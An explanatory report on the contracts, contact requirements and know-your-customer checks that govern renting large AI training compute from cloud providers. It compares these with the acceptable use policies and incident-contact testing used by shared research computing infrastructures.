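# Usage terms and accountability clauses for cloud access to large AI training compute

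## How AI training compute is rented and how research computers are shared

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Building a data centre for this has a large upfront cost, so many developers instead rent from compute providers, companies that hire out computing power for training or running AI models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud are large general clouds, while CoreWeave is a neocloud, a provider that specialises in AI chips. Compute providers usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. The provider maintains the machines and does not usually inspect the software.

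Because of the provider's distance, much depends on the contract, which sets out who may use the chips, who is responsible for what happens on them, what the customer must declare and when the provider may cut off access. Universities and national laboratories have faced the same questions for decades with the large computers they share among researchers. Their answers look quite different, partly because their users are not buying anything.

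### Reserving a cluster

A hypothetical start-up wants 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, about 17.7 million chip-hours. It orders them through a reseller, which buys from a cloud provider. The start-up has to reserve the chips because a large training run needs all of them at once and close together. On-demand rental, where a customer pays by the hour for whatever machines are free, does not guarantee this.

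AWS sells such reservations as Capacity Blocks. At launch, AWS (2023) offered blocks of one to 14 days and up to 64 instances. An instance is one rented machine, here with eight H100s, so the largest block held 512 chips. AWS has since raised the limits. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a reservation can last up to 182 days, though reservations longer than 14 days must be in whole weeks, and a customer can combine blocks to reach up to 256 instances. The start-up needs 1,024 instances, four times that limit, and would have to reserve them for 91 days rather than 90.

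AWS describes Capacity Blocks as reservations that customers pay for upfront. Under its Service Terms of 11 May 2026, customers cannot cancel or modify a block, get a refund, transfer or resell the block, or request one through a third party. On a plain reading, the ban on third-party requests also rules out the start-up's reseller.

A cluster of this size therefore calls for a negotiated contract, and few of those are public. One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. CoreWeave filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with some figures and passages blacked out. OpenAI buys "reserved instances", meaning exclusive use of a stated amount and type of hardware, and each purchase has its own order form. The agreement runs until the last order form ends. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable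 to pay its fees at any point in the next four months, which suggests that providers worry about nonpayment when they set aside hardware for a single customer.

### The chain of contracts

Several companies are usually involved between the maker of a chip and the person who uses the finished model, and each contract normally binds only the parties that signed it. Some companies have more than one role. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave with chips, owns shares in it, and buys computing capacity from it. Converge Digest, in *NVIDIA to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity*, reported a $6.3 billion order of September 2025 under which Nvidia buys, until April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to others.

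The next party is the data centre's operator, which may be the cloud provider itself or another firm. CoreWeave promised OpenAI not to give any core part of the service to an outside subcontractor without written approval, and it is responsible for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own.

The reseller is the most important link for the start-up, and cloud providers treat resellers in different ways. Under Google's public-sector agreement for sales through partners, the customer and the reseller sign an order form that incorporates Google's master agreement, and Google supplies the service directly. A start-up on that model owes duties to both Google and the reseller. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, say that where CoreWeave authorises resale, every reference to the "Customer" means the reseller. (This sentence appears in a passage about service credits,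 but its wording covers the whole document.) The start-up would then have obligations only under its contract with the reseller, not directly to CoreWeave. Revolgy, which resells Google Cloud, has a contract of its own that combines an order, general terms and terms specific to Google's platform.

If the start-up signs only with the reseller, the cloud provider can still impose duties on it through a flow-down clause, a term that requires a customer to impose the same duty on its own customers. The US government relies on the same chain of obligations in its rule on remote access to advanced chips, effective 19 November 2026.

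If the start-up lets a drug company fine-tune the new model on the rented chips, the drug company becomes a user of the cloud without dealing with the cloud provider. The AWS Customer Agreement of 1 June 2026 would include such a company in its definition of an "End User", which covers anyone who uses the customer's content or the services, directly or through another user, under the customer's account. AWS holds the customer responsible for all its End Users. The definition excludes anyone who works under their own AWS account, so a reseller is responsible for the start-up as an End User if the start-up uses the reseller's account, but not if the reseller opens a separate account for it. OpenAI may also use CoreWeave's machines to serve its own customers, but it may not resell the machines unless CoreWeave agrees.

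### Which document prevails

A customer accepts more than one document. The master agreement covers payment, liability, suspension and termination. Service terms add rules for particular products, such as the ban on reselling Capacity Blocks. The acceptable use policy (AUP) lists what users may and may not do. An order form sets the quantity, the type of hardware and usually the dates and the price. On a self-service cloud, the customer's online reservation sets these instead.

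These documents can contradict one another, so providers rank them. At AWS the Service Terms prevail over the Customer Agreement, which prevails over the AUP and the other policies. Terms that a customer prints on its own purchase order have no effect. The Customer Agreement, for example, forbids customers to resell AWS services, but the Service Terms let them sell the unused part of one kind of reservation, called a Reserved Instance, on a marketplace that AWS runs. These sales are allowed because the Service Terms rank higher. For Capacity Blocks, the Service Terms also forbid resale, so the two documents don't conflict.

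Other providers rank their documents differently. Akamai ranks its use policy near the top in the master agreement for the cloud it bought from Linode.

| Rank | AWS, published terms | CoreWeave, contract with OpenAI | Akamai, master agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service Terms | Order form | Data processing agreement |
| 2 | Customer Agreement | Exhibits, including the AUP | Use policy |
| 3 | AUP and other policies | Body of the agreement | Programme terms |
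| 4 | | Technical documentation | Service order |
| 5 | | | Service level agreement |
| 6 | | | Master agreement |

Because the order form ranks first in the CoreWeave contract, OpenAI could in principle negotiate an exception to the AUP there. Outsiders would not learn of it, because the parties treat order forms as confidential. Akamai's ranking prevents an order form from creating such an exception. In the body of its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave also gave up the right to terminate over a breach of the AUP, "notwithstanding" anything to the contrary elsewhere. A clause that begins this way is meant to override the order in the table.

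Negotiated terms are also more stable. OpenAI's contract includes a fixed version of the AUP as an exhibit. AWS can change its Customer Agreement and policies by posting new versions on its website, and CoreWeave reserves the right to amend its standard terms without notice. The AUP for a start-up on published terms could therefore change halfway through its 90 days.

### Four roles for a compute provider

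A provider that rents out a cluster of this size knows things about the customer that a government may want to know. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should act as intermediaries between regulators and the developers of the most capable models, much as banks do to combat money laundering. They describe four roles for providers.

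As a securer, the provider protects the model, its training data and the algorithms behind it with physical and digital defences. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can later trace an incident to a real company. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity, the kind of work on the chips, and whether a training run has passed a legal threshold. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities separately, since a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it.

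They think a provider could probably use billing data and basic hardware measurements to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and to work out how much computing a job used. The provider could not check which data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They concede that a customer might disguise its work, and they offer a conceptual model, not a finished policy. Their main case study was US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

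Providers already guard their data centres because customers demand it, and they keep usage records for billing. The verification and enforcement roles are more demanding, because a provider must question a paying customer and perhaps turn it away, and it needs a contractual right to do either. AWS's standard terms include such rights. For example, AWS can ask for information to check that a customer is complying. OpenAI had the bargaining power to negotiate narrower rights for CoreWeave, which can collect statistics on matters such as capacity utilisation, error rates and security events, but none that would reveal OpenAI's data. Those statistics may still be enough to measure the amount of computing.

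### Developers that own their data centres

Rental terms do not bind a developer that trains on its own machines, because no rental contract covers them. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a firm that provides most of its computing internally. Meta also rents from CoreWeave under a master agreement that, like OpenAI's, is built around order forms. CoreWeave's terms therefore apply to Meta's training runs on CoreWeave's chips, but not to those in Meta's own data centres.

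Heim and colleagues propose treating companies that use their own compute as compute providers, so that a company could not escape the rules by describing its use as internal. This would require legislation or regulation. Many of the largest developers fall between owning their compute and renting it as ordinary customers. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with both AWS and Google. In such close partnerships, the provider may also have a stake in the customer's success.

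### How researchers get onto a shared machine

To get time on a research computer, a scientist writes a proposal that sets out what the project will compute and how much time it needs. Reviewers compare the proposals, and each successful project receives an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time for a stated purpose. The scientist who holds the allocation is its principal investigator (PI) and answers for everyone who uses it, including doctoral students and outside collaborators.

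The people who run a shared research computer have often never met its users, so they rely on each user's home organisation, the university or laboratory that employs the researcher, to confirm the user's identity. They receive this confirmation through an identity federation, a group of organisations that accept one another's logins under shared rules. In a typical login, the researcher opens the computing service's page, picks their university from a list and types a password on the university's own site. The university sends back a signed message with an identifier and usually a name and an affiliation. The service trusts the message because both sides belong to the federation. It then looks up which projects the researcher has joined and deducts the computing time from the right allocation.

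The start-up has no equivalent of the home organisation. It vouches for its own staff when it gives them accounts, and the only outside check on the start-up is, at best, the one the reseller made when it took the order.

### One acceptable use policy for many machines

A researcher may use machines in several countries within one project, and each operator used to have its own acceptable use policy. In *Implementers Guide to the WISE Baseline Acceptable Use Policy*, Groep and Neilson (2019) observe that people tend to click through such notices and are more likely to read one if they see fewer of them. Ideally, then, users would see a single text once, when they register. Because the wording varied between operators, comparing policies took work, and each operator felt it had to show its own version to be safe.

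According to GÉANT, the association of Europe's research networks, the common text grew out of a comparison of 11 existing policies by AARC, an EU-funded project on access to research services. AARC found that most of the policies had a common origin, and it used one set of clauses from that family, known as JSPG, as its template. In March 2019 the WISE community, which brings together security staff from research infrastructures, adopted the result as the WISE Baseline AUP.

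The policy opens with a preamble that names the body granting access and the purpose of the access. Groep and Neilson's sample purpose is the study of short-range correlations between nucleons, by knocking pairs of protons out of helium-3 with electrons. (OpenAI's permitted purpose at CoreWeave is its business operations.) Ten clauses follow:

1. Keep to the stated purpose and limits, show consideration for other users, and help to resolve problems that your use causes.
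2. Use the services lawfully and do not get round administrative or security controls.
3. Respect intellectual property and confidentiality agreements.
4. Protect your passwords and keys, and never share them on purpose.
5. Keep your registration details correct and current.
6. Report security breaches, stolen credentials and misuse promptly to the security contact.
7. Rely on the services only as far as a service level agreement provides; otherwise the risk is yours.
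8. The privacy statements govern the handling of your personal data.
9. The operator may restrict or suspend your use without prior notice or compensation.
10. If you break the rules you may be liable, and the operator may suspend your account and inform your home organisation or the police.

A research community may add terms, such as a requirement to acknowledge the machine in publications or a ban on re-identifying people in pseudonymised data, but it may not reword or renumber the ten clauses or add anything that conflicts with them. Privacy notices and service levels sit in separate documents, and GÉANT allows optional terms of service for matters not covered elsewhere, such as ownership of intellectual property. The general text therefore prevails over the particular one, the reverse of AWS's order. Because no community can negotiate an exemption, an operator that accepts users from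 a dozen communities can count on all of them having agreed to the same ten rules.

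## Named contacts: who answers for an account

When a provider notices a problem with a rented cluster, such as an attack from it on someone else's network or an unpaid invoice, it has to reach a person at the customer who can fix it. Contracts can therefore require named contacts, which may be individual employees or a mailbox that several people read. Whoever responds needs the authority to act, for example to stop a job at night without first finding a director.

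Six kinds of contact make sense for a large training run:

| Contact | Why the provider gets in touch | What the contact must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Account owner | Changes to the contract, lost access to the account | Sign for the company and replace the other contacts |
| Billing | Failed or disputed payments | Approve a payment |
| Operations | Hardware faults and maintenance | Move or restart work |
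| Security | Break-ins, stolen passwords, reports of abuse | Disconnect machines and cancel passwords without asking first |
| Legal | Court orders and formal notices of breach | Accept a notice on the company's behalf |
| Training lead | Questions about the run itself | Explain the run, pause it and save its state |

The start-up's security contact and its training lead may disagree about when to disconnect suspicious machines. All 8,192 chips work on the same model, so disconnecting a few machines could halt the whole run, losing 8,192 chip-hours for every hour it is stopped. The training lead will want to save the model's state first. The contract should let the security contact disconnect the machines without waiting, because an intruder may be copying the model in the meantime.

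### Contacts in research policies

The WISE Baseline AUP ends with blanks for an administrative contact and a security contact. In AARC's *Acceptable Use Policy Template*, the infrastructure fills in an email address for each. Clause 5 requires users to keep their own details correct. Users must also report stolen credentials to the security contact and to whoever issued the credentials.

The UK's IRIS (2021), which provides shared computing for research supported by the Science and Technology Facilities Council, filled in the contact blanks in its policy with a support mailbox and a security mailbox. Neither address names a person. The policy sets no deadline for IRIS to respond, and IRIS lists no service level agreement that might set one.

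Research projects also have a named person on the user's side, the principal investigator (PI). ACCESS, a US programme that allocates time on research computers, sets out the PI's duties in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The PI must vet everyone who joins the project, attest that each login belongs to the intended person, make sure that members follow the rules, and remove them as soon as they lose their authorisation. Members agree that the PI may suspend or end their access.

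ACCESS also requires members themselves to keep their identity, employer and contact details current and verifiable, and to use an address from their present organisation as their main email. They accept the policy again every 12 months, which is a chance to notice that someone has changed jobs.

### Contacts on an AWS account

A commercial account may require much less contact information. AWS requires a valid email address and form of payment. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorised or not, unless AWS caused the problem by breaching the agreement. This duty is at least as broad as the PI's, but it usually falls on a company, and AWS does not require the company to name a person in charge of the work.

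AWS customers can add one billing, one operations and one security contact, each of which can be a mailing list. AWS has no separate field for a legal contact or a training lead. It advises businesses to give a company phone number and email address, since an account tied to one employee's details can be hard to recover after that employee leaves. Tenable's *2.2 Maintain current AWS account contact details*, a check for auditing AWS accounts, recommends phone numbers that forward calls to several people where feasible.

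The security contact is optional, but it gives AWS a second address for abuse notices, which it sends when someone reports an attack or spam from a customer's machines. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, these notices go only to the account's primary email address if the customer hasn't added a security contact. For customers on the more expensive support plans, AWS also alerts the staff who look after their account.

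AWS warns that it might block a customer's resources or suspend the account if the customer does not reply within 24 hours. The customer can dispute the report or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time, but someone has to read the email first. If AWS blocked the start-up's whole cluster for one day, the start-up would lose about 197,000 chip-hours, just over 1% of its reservation.

### Testing whether anyone replies

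Registered addresses go out of date, so research infrastructures test theirs with "communication challenges". eduGAIN, a service that links identity federations around the world, emails each federation's security contact a unique link and records when someone opens it. It closes the test after a week, because a later reply would probably be useless in a real incident, and then follows up with those who did not answer.

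Tests of a contact differ in how much they prove. GÉANT lists five levels: the message arrives, an automatic system answers, a person answers, a person who knows the subject answers, and the team can investigate and resolve an incident. A click on a link shows at most that a person answered, which is the third level.

EGI, a federation of research computing centres, ran its first test of every site in 2018. EGI CSIRT's *Assessment of the incident response processes in a Distributed Infrastructure* (2019) reports that 66% of the contacts clicked within an hour, two took 39 days and nine never clicked. EGI repeated the exercise in April 2020, with a reminder after four days. *EGI-CSIRT Operational Security* (Brillault, 2020) mentions one site with no security contact, one with an outdated contact and three with email faults. EGI had fixed the missing and outdated contacts by then. The table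 compares both tests with three of eduGAIN's.

| Test | Contacts | Replied within 4 hours | Within 24 hours | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGI, 2018 | 272 | 79% | 86% | 96% |
| EGI, April 2020 | 261 | – | – | 91% |
| eduGAIN, December 2022 | 47 | – | – | 81% |
| eduGAIN, December 2023 | 48 | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| eduGAIN, November 2025 | 61 | 33% | 57% | 59% |

The eduGAIN tests lasted five days in 2022 and 2023 (eduGAIN, 2022; eduGAIN, 2023). The 2025 test lasted seven, yet it had the lowest response rate so far. eduGAIN had just made security contacts compulsory, but the published lists don't support the idea that this lowered the rate by bringing in federations with less practice. Of the 47 federations that were also in the 2023 test, 28 replied in 2025 (60%), as did eight of the 14 others (57%).

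eduGAIN (2025) suspects a change in the test itself. In 2025 contacts had to solve a simple sum after opening the link, to show that a person was handling the messages. Some contacts may have distrusted an email that asked them to do arithmetic. It is also possible that mail filters, which often open links to check them, had inflated the earlier results. If so, the 2025 figure is closer to the truth. eduGAIN says that the drop needs more investigation.

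eduGAIN sent its 2025 messages at random times over 24 hours and concluded from the reply times that contacts watch their mailboxes outside office hours. The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that every contact works eight hours a day and answers immediately when at work. A message sent at a random time would get a reply within four hours if it arrived during those eight hours or the four hours before them, which is half of the day. In the test, 20 of the 36 contacts who replied did so within four hours, or 56%. Office hours alone could nearly explain that.

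Regular tests seem to improve security contacts. For *GridPP Site Security Survey*, Doidge and Crooks (2026) asked 17 UK sites that provide computing for particle physics to score themselves from 0 to 3 on ten security measures. Fifteen sites reported the top score for having a documented and tested security contact, and no other measure got the top score from more than one site. Doidge and Crooks credit EGI's tests for this. The comparison somewhat overstates how much better the contacts are than the other measures, because the top score requires an outside review and EGI's tests provide one for the contacts.

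A test also needs consequences for those that fail it. In 2019 IGTF, which accredits the bodies that issue digital identities to researchers, tested about 60 organisations, and 82% answered within one working day. *Security Coordination Communications Challenges* (Groep, 2022) reports that, of those that did not respond, four had their contact details corrected and two lost their place in the set of trusted bodies that IGTF distributes. eduGAIN has chosen a similar penalty for federations that name no contact. By early December 2025, 65 of its 83 federations had named one. Vaghetti (2025), in *eduGAIN Update*, warned the rest that they faced technical suspension if they missed the 31 December deadline, although they could ask for more time.

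That rule covers only the federations, not the universities inside them. Organisations that declare they meet Sirtfi, a security framework for federations, must publish a security contact (Kelsey, 2024, *Sirtfi Version 2*). In October 2025, eduGAIN (2025) found such a contact for 35% of identity providers, the login services that home organisations run. An operator that needs to ask a university about a stolen password may therefore have to go through the federation, much as a cloud provider may have to go through a reseller.

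Even good contacts need someone in charge. In a joint drill, the security teams of EGI and OSG, its US counterpart, failed to trace a simulated attack, although the organisers extended the exercise from four hours to seven days. Wartel (2020), in *OSG-EGI Security drill*, praised both teams' technical skills and blamed the lack of central coordination, which was "everybody's job, which effectively means nobody's job". His slides also include the organiser's admission that the drill was badly designed, so it is not a fair measure of either team. Even so, shared responsibility is a real problem for contracts that list a mailbox and no person.

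### A 3 a.m. call to a reseller

Suppose one of the start-up's machines begins to attack a website at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the cloud provider follows AWS's published practice, it traces the machine's internet address to an account. The start-up's position then depends on who holds that account.

If the start-up works inside the reseller's account, the notice goes to the reseller. The start-up is only an End User, and AWS gives End Users no support without a separate agreement. The reseller has to work out which customer was using the machine and then find that customer's phone number. If the reseller's staff first read the notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 30 hours have passed, and the provider may already have blocked the machines. The start-up will also find it hard to object, because AWS tells customers who suspect a block to write from the account's main address or its security contact's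 address, and the reseller controls both.

The provider could also suspend the whole account, which would cut off every other customer in it. Something similar happened in an EGI drill in March 2019. Sites traced malicious jobs to a login called "Pilot submitter" and suspended it. According to EGI CSIRT, they realised an hour later that they had in effect suspended an entire research community, which submitted its members' jobs through that login. EGI has since treated such communities as part of incident response, and in 2020 it planned to test their contacts in the same way as its sites' contacts.

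Giving the start-up a separate account solves part of the problem, since the start-up can then register its own address as the primary one. But the reseller may manage all its customers' accounts as a group, and AWS lets the group's manager set the same security contact on every account. According to AWS, changing that contact requires access to the group's management account, which the reseller would normally keep to itself. AWS also lets its partners name themselves as the security contact on a customer's account, so that both receive abuse notices at the same time.

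The simplest arrangement is a separate account whose security contact is a mailing list that reaches both companies. The list should trigger a paging service that rings whoever is on duty, because people are unlikely to read email at 3 a.m. Research computing has no ready model for round-the-clock response. eduGAIN's security team promises a four-hour response in business hours and only its best effort at other times. TF-CSIRT lists the business hours of EGI's team as 9 to 5, Monday to Friday.

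### A draft contact clause

The start-up's contract could include the clause below. The cloud provider would put the same duties in its contract with the reseller, as a flow-down clause.

1. **Contacts.** The Customer shall register an account owner, a security contact and a training lead, each with a deputy, and shall report any change within one business day. A reseller shall register its own contacts and those of the Customer with the Provider.
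2. **Authority.** The security contact and deputy may disconnect machines and cancel credentials without further approval. The training lead and deputy may pause the run.
3. **Urgent notices.** The Provider shall telephone and email the security contacts of the Customer and the reseller at the same time. A person at the Customer shall acknowledge the notice within one hour, at any time of day. If nobody has done so after 30 minutes, the Provider shall call the deputy. Each side shall prove its identity with a code agreed in advance.
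4. **Reply.** Within four hours of the notice, a person with authority under paragraph 2 shall tell the Provider what the Customer has done about the problem.
5. **Tests.** The Provider shall test the contacts before it hands over the machines and every 30 days after that, without warning. At least one test shall take place between midnight and 6 a.m. in the contact's time zone. Only an answer from a person counts.
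6. **Failed tests.** The Customer shall correct a failed contact within two business days, and the Provider shall then repeat the test. The Provider may not suspend the service because of a single failed test.

The four-hour limit matches EGI CSIRT's *Site Checklist*, which gives sites four hours to follow up a request from the security team during an incident. The one-hour limit is stricter than research practice, since a third of EGI's contacts missed it in 2018. But a start-up with one very large run can pay people to be on call, whereas several of the sites that Doidge and Crooks surveyed have only one administrator. The tests must be frequent because a yearly test, which suits a permanent university centre, could miss a 90-day rental.

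Resellers may resist the first paragraph because it gives the cloud provider a list of customers it could approach directly. The contract can forbid the provider from using the list for sales. A reseller could instead offer a forwarding number that hides the customer's name, but the provider would then depend on the reseller's phone system in the middle of the night. Either way, the provider should run the tests itself because, as Groep notes, a test may do little to build the trust of anyone who did not run it.

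## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

A start-up can hide who owns it even if it registers a security contact who answers at any hour. To identify the owners, a provider can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking practice that covers a customer's identity, owners and reasons for buying. US law requires banks to run these checks and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

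US cloud providers had no duty to check who their customers were or who owned them when Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed one for the largest AI training runs. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method but had no standard set of data, according to industry statements summarised in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

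### A check in six steps

The start-up would first supply the details on a list that Egan and Heim adapted from banking: its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and each beneficial owner (a person who ultimately owns or controls the company), it would add any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. It would also outline what it wants the chips for and who, if anyone, will sublet them. A shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business, can supply nearly all of this truthfully because it has a certificate of incorporation and someone who has agreed to be its director.

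The provider then verifies the details against company registers and other government records. A match proves that the company exists, but not that anyone works there. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) describes such a mismatch at a Singapore company whose subsidiary rents out AI chips. Many honest companies also register an address where they do no work, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask more questions. An office visit or a technical conversation with the training lead is harder to fake, because a shell company has no engineers who could run 8,192 chips and would have to borrow some from its hidden parent.

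To trace ownership, the provider asks who owns the customer, then who owns that owner, until it reaches individuals or a company that no other company controls. Such a company is the ultimate parent, and the US rule of November 2026 depends on where that parent is headquartered, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Evidence of ownership includes share registers, annual accounts and shareholder agreements.

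FinCEN defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a fund that owns 40% of the start-up. Multiplying the shares gives the investor 24%, just under the threshold. But owning 60% of the fund may let the investor decide how it votes its entire 40%, so the provider should check who controls each stake as well as multiplying shares.

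A parent company can evade this step in several ways. It can pay nominees to hold shares in their own names, split its stake among investors who each stay below 25%, or put a company in the chain whose home country keeps its owners secret. It may also use contracts instead of shares. The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) notes that Alibaba Group Holding, a Cayman Islands company, has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba China. Alibaba discloses this, but a less open company could use a similar contract to conceal its influence. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US duty to report beneficial owners to FinCEN, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

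The fourth step is to compare every name with official lists. The main US lists are the Treasury's list of people and companies under sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. A new shell company is unlikely to be on any list, because nobody has investigated it yet. Names can also mislead, since a person may use a Chinese name in company records and an English one in business. The Business Times found that a former director of an Alibaba-owned company shared a former Alibaba executive's Chinese name, but it had no independent confirmation that they were the same person. A date of birth could show whether they were.

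With this information, the provider rates the risk and decides whether to accept the order, ask more questions or refuse. Egan and Heim's warning signs include owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, heavy data traffic with that country, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. Some of these signs would also flag honest customers, such as a company whose director also holds a post at a Chinese university.

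A shell company can avoid several of the signs by registering in a friendly country and appointing local directors, but it will find it harder to explain where its money came from. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the start-up's reservation costs about $44 million. A company with no sales must have got that money from somebody, so the provider should ask for investment agreements and bank records. If the parent sent the money through a fund, the provider has to trace it back further.

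The provider also has to repeat the check, because the start-up's ownership and funding can change. If another company buys the start-up in the third week, the provider will have checked the wrong owner. For a 90-day rental, the provider could check again when it hands over the machines and whenever the start-up reports a change. The contract should require reports of changes anywhere in the chain of ownership, because a buyer could acquire the start-up's parent without changing the start-up's own share register.

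The start-up's reseller complicates all six steps, because the cloud provider may know only the reseller. A flow-down clause can require the reseller to run the check and keep the documents for the provider to inspect. But the reseller earns money on the sale, so for an order this large the provider has good reason to repeat at least the ownership and funding steps itself.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

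Egan and Heim would require the full check only for customers whose total compute, measured in FLOP, exceeds a threshold. They suggest starting at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Their scheme covers domestic as well as foreign customers. It applies mainly to large clouds, but they leave open whether it should also cover companies that train on their own chips.

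Egan and Heim propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours, warn the customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access if the customer reaches the threshold without a completed check. They expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because orders this large are negotiated in advance. They also expect most customers to stay far below the threshold or go well past it.

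The start-up would be close to the threshold. If its H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, compared with outside estimates of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for training GPT-4. Egan and Heim want the threshold reviewed regularly, partly because training runs were doubling in size every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest runs grow between eightfold and 64-fold in three years, and a threshold kept at the 2023 level would cover many more developers than Egan and Heim intended.

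Providers would keep records of customers they accepted or refused above the threshold, but would report to the government only those that matched an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim also want the Commerce Department to require a licence for supplying this much computing to companies on the Entity List.

The scheme's proposers acknowledge that it does not address computing for models already in use, and that some smaller, specialised models raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons but need little computing. They also acknowledge that a customer's total may mislead, because experiments and failed attempts can bring a project's computing to two to four times what the final training run needs.

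Customers might also divide a project to stay below the threshold. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, bank customers split theirs into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Splitting is harder with AI training, which works best on chips close together. But a customer could train for 45 days under one company's name, save the model and continue under another's. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, although competition law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

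Proposed measures against shell companies include government investigations and spot checks, which are feasible while few customers rent on this scale. Other proposals are rewards for whistleblowers and substantial penalties for providers that break the rules. Experience in banking supports the case for penalties. Regulators did not enforce US reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, though customers also became more evasive.

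### The 2024 cloud proposal and SB 1047

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal grew out of two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using rented American servers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that work stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

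The proposal would have required US providers of IaaS to run a customer identification programme. According to Allison and Triolo, providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and taken steps to identify beneficial owners. This duty would have applied regardless of how much computing a customer used, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme. It would have affected American customers too, because a provider has to ask everyone before it can tell who is foreign. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers verify foreign customers. The department could have exempted a provider that followed approved practices for preventing abuse.

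A provider would have had to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The report would have covered the expected computing power, the start and end dates, the model, and the customer's security practices. Providers cannot see most of this themselves, so the trade group i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked the department to let them rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would make the duty workable, but a customer willing to hide its parent company would probably also sign a false certificate.

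The proposal lost one of its two legal foundations when Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025. When the White House (2025) extended a related national emergency that March, it still listed Executive Order 13984 and did not note any revocation. The department therefore kept its authority for the identity checks, but not the order behind the AI reports. Also in March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy, still described the rule as proposed.

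California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, took a narrower approach. One section set duties for operators of a "computing cluster", defined as machines on a fast data-centre network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", initially one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, with a lower threshold for fine-tuning an existing covered model.

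The operator would then have recorded the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details, and means and source of payment. It would also have assessed whether the customer planned to train a covered model, and checked again before each further use on that scale. It would have had to log the internet addresses and times of each access, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

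Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, left out that bill's duties for cluster operators.

| | Egan and Heim | 2024 proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to identify | Any above the threshold | All foreign customers | Any using enough computing for a covered model |
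| Beneficial owners | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Who receives information | Government, about high-risk customers | Commerce Department, about large foreign training runs | State attorney general, on request |
| The start-up | Probably covered | Covered if foreign | Probably not covered |

The start-up would probably have fallen outside SB 1047 because its reservation costs less than half of the $100 million threshold and its run falls short of 10²⁶ operations. Its chips also have at most about a third of the capacity needed to count as a "computing cluster", though they might be part of a larger one.

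### How a university vouches for a researcher

When a home organisation confirms a researcher's identity, it can also use the REFEDS Assurance Framework (REFEDS, 2023) to tell the computing centre how thorough its check was. REFEDS is a forum for research identity federations. Its framework defines three levels, and each includes the requirements of the one below.

| Level | What the home organisation has checked |
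|---|---|
| Low | The user is a real person who controls an email address, phone number or other contact point. The user states their own identity. |
| Medium | The user has shown identity evidence that appears genuine and appears to belong to them. |
| High | The organisation has also tested the security features of any document that has them, and confirmed with a trusted source that the identity exists. |

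A colleague can vouch for someone at the high level, but only if the colleague has passed a high-level check and contacts the organisation directly. An organisation can also make a separate "local-enterprise" claim, which means that the check would be good enough to let the user into the organisation's own critical systems, such as those that manage spending or staff records. This is useful evidence because the organisation itself would suffer if the check were wrong.

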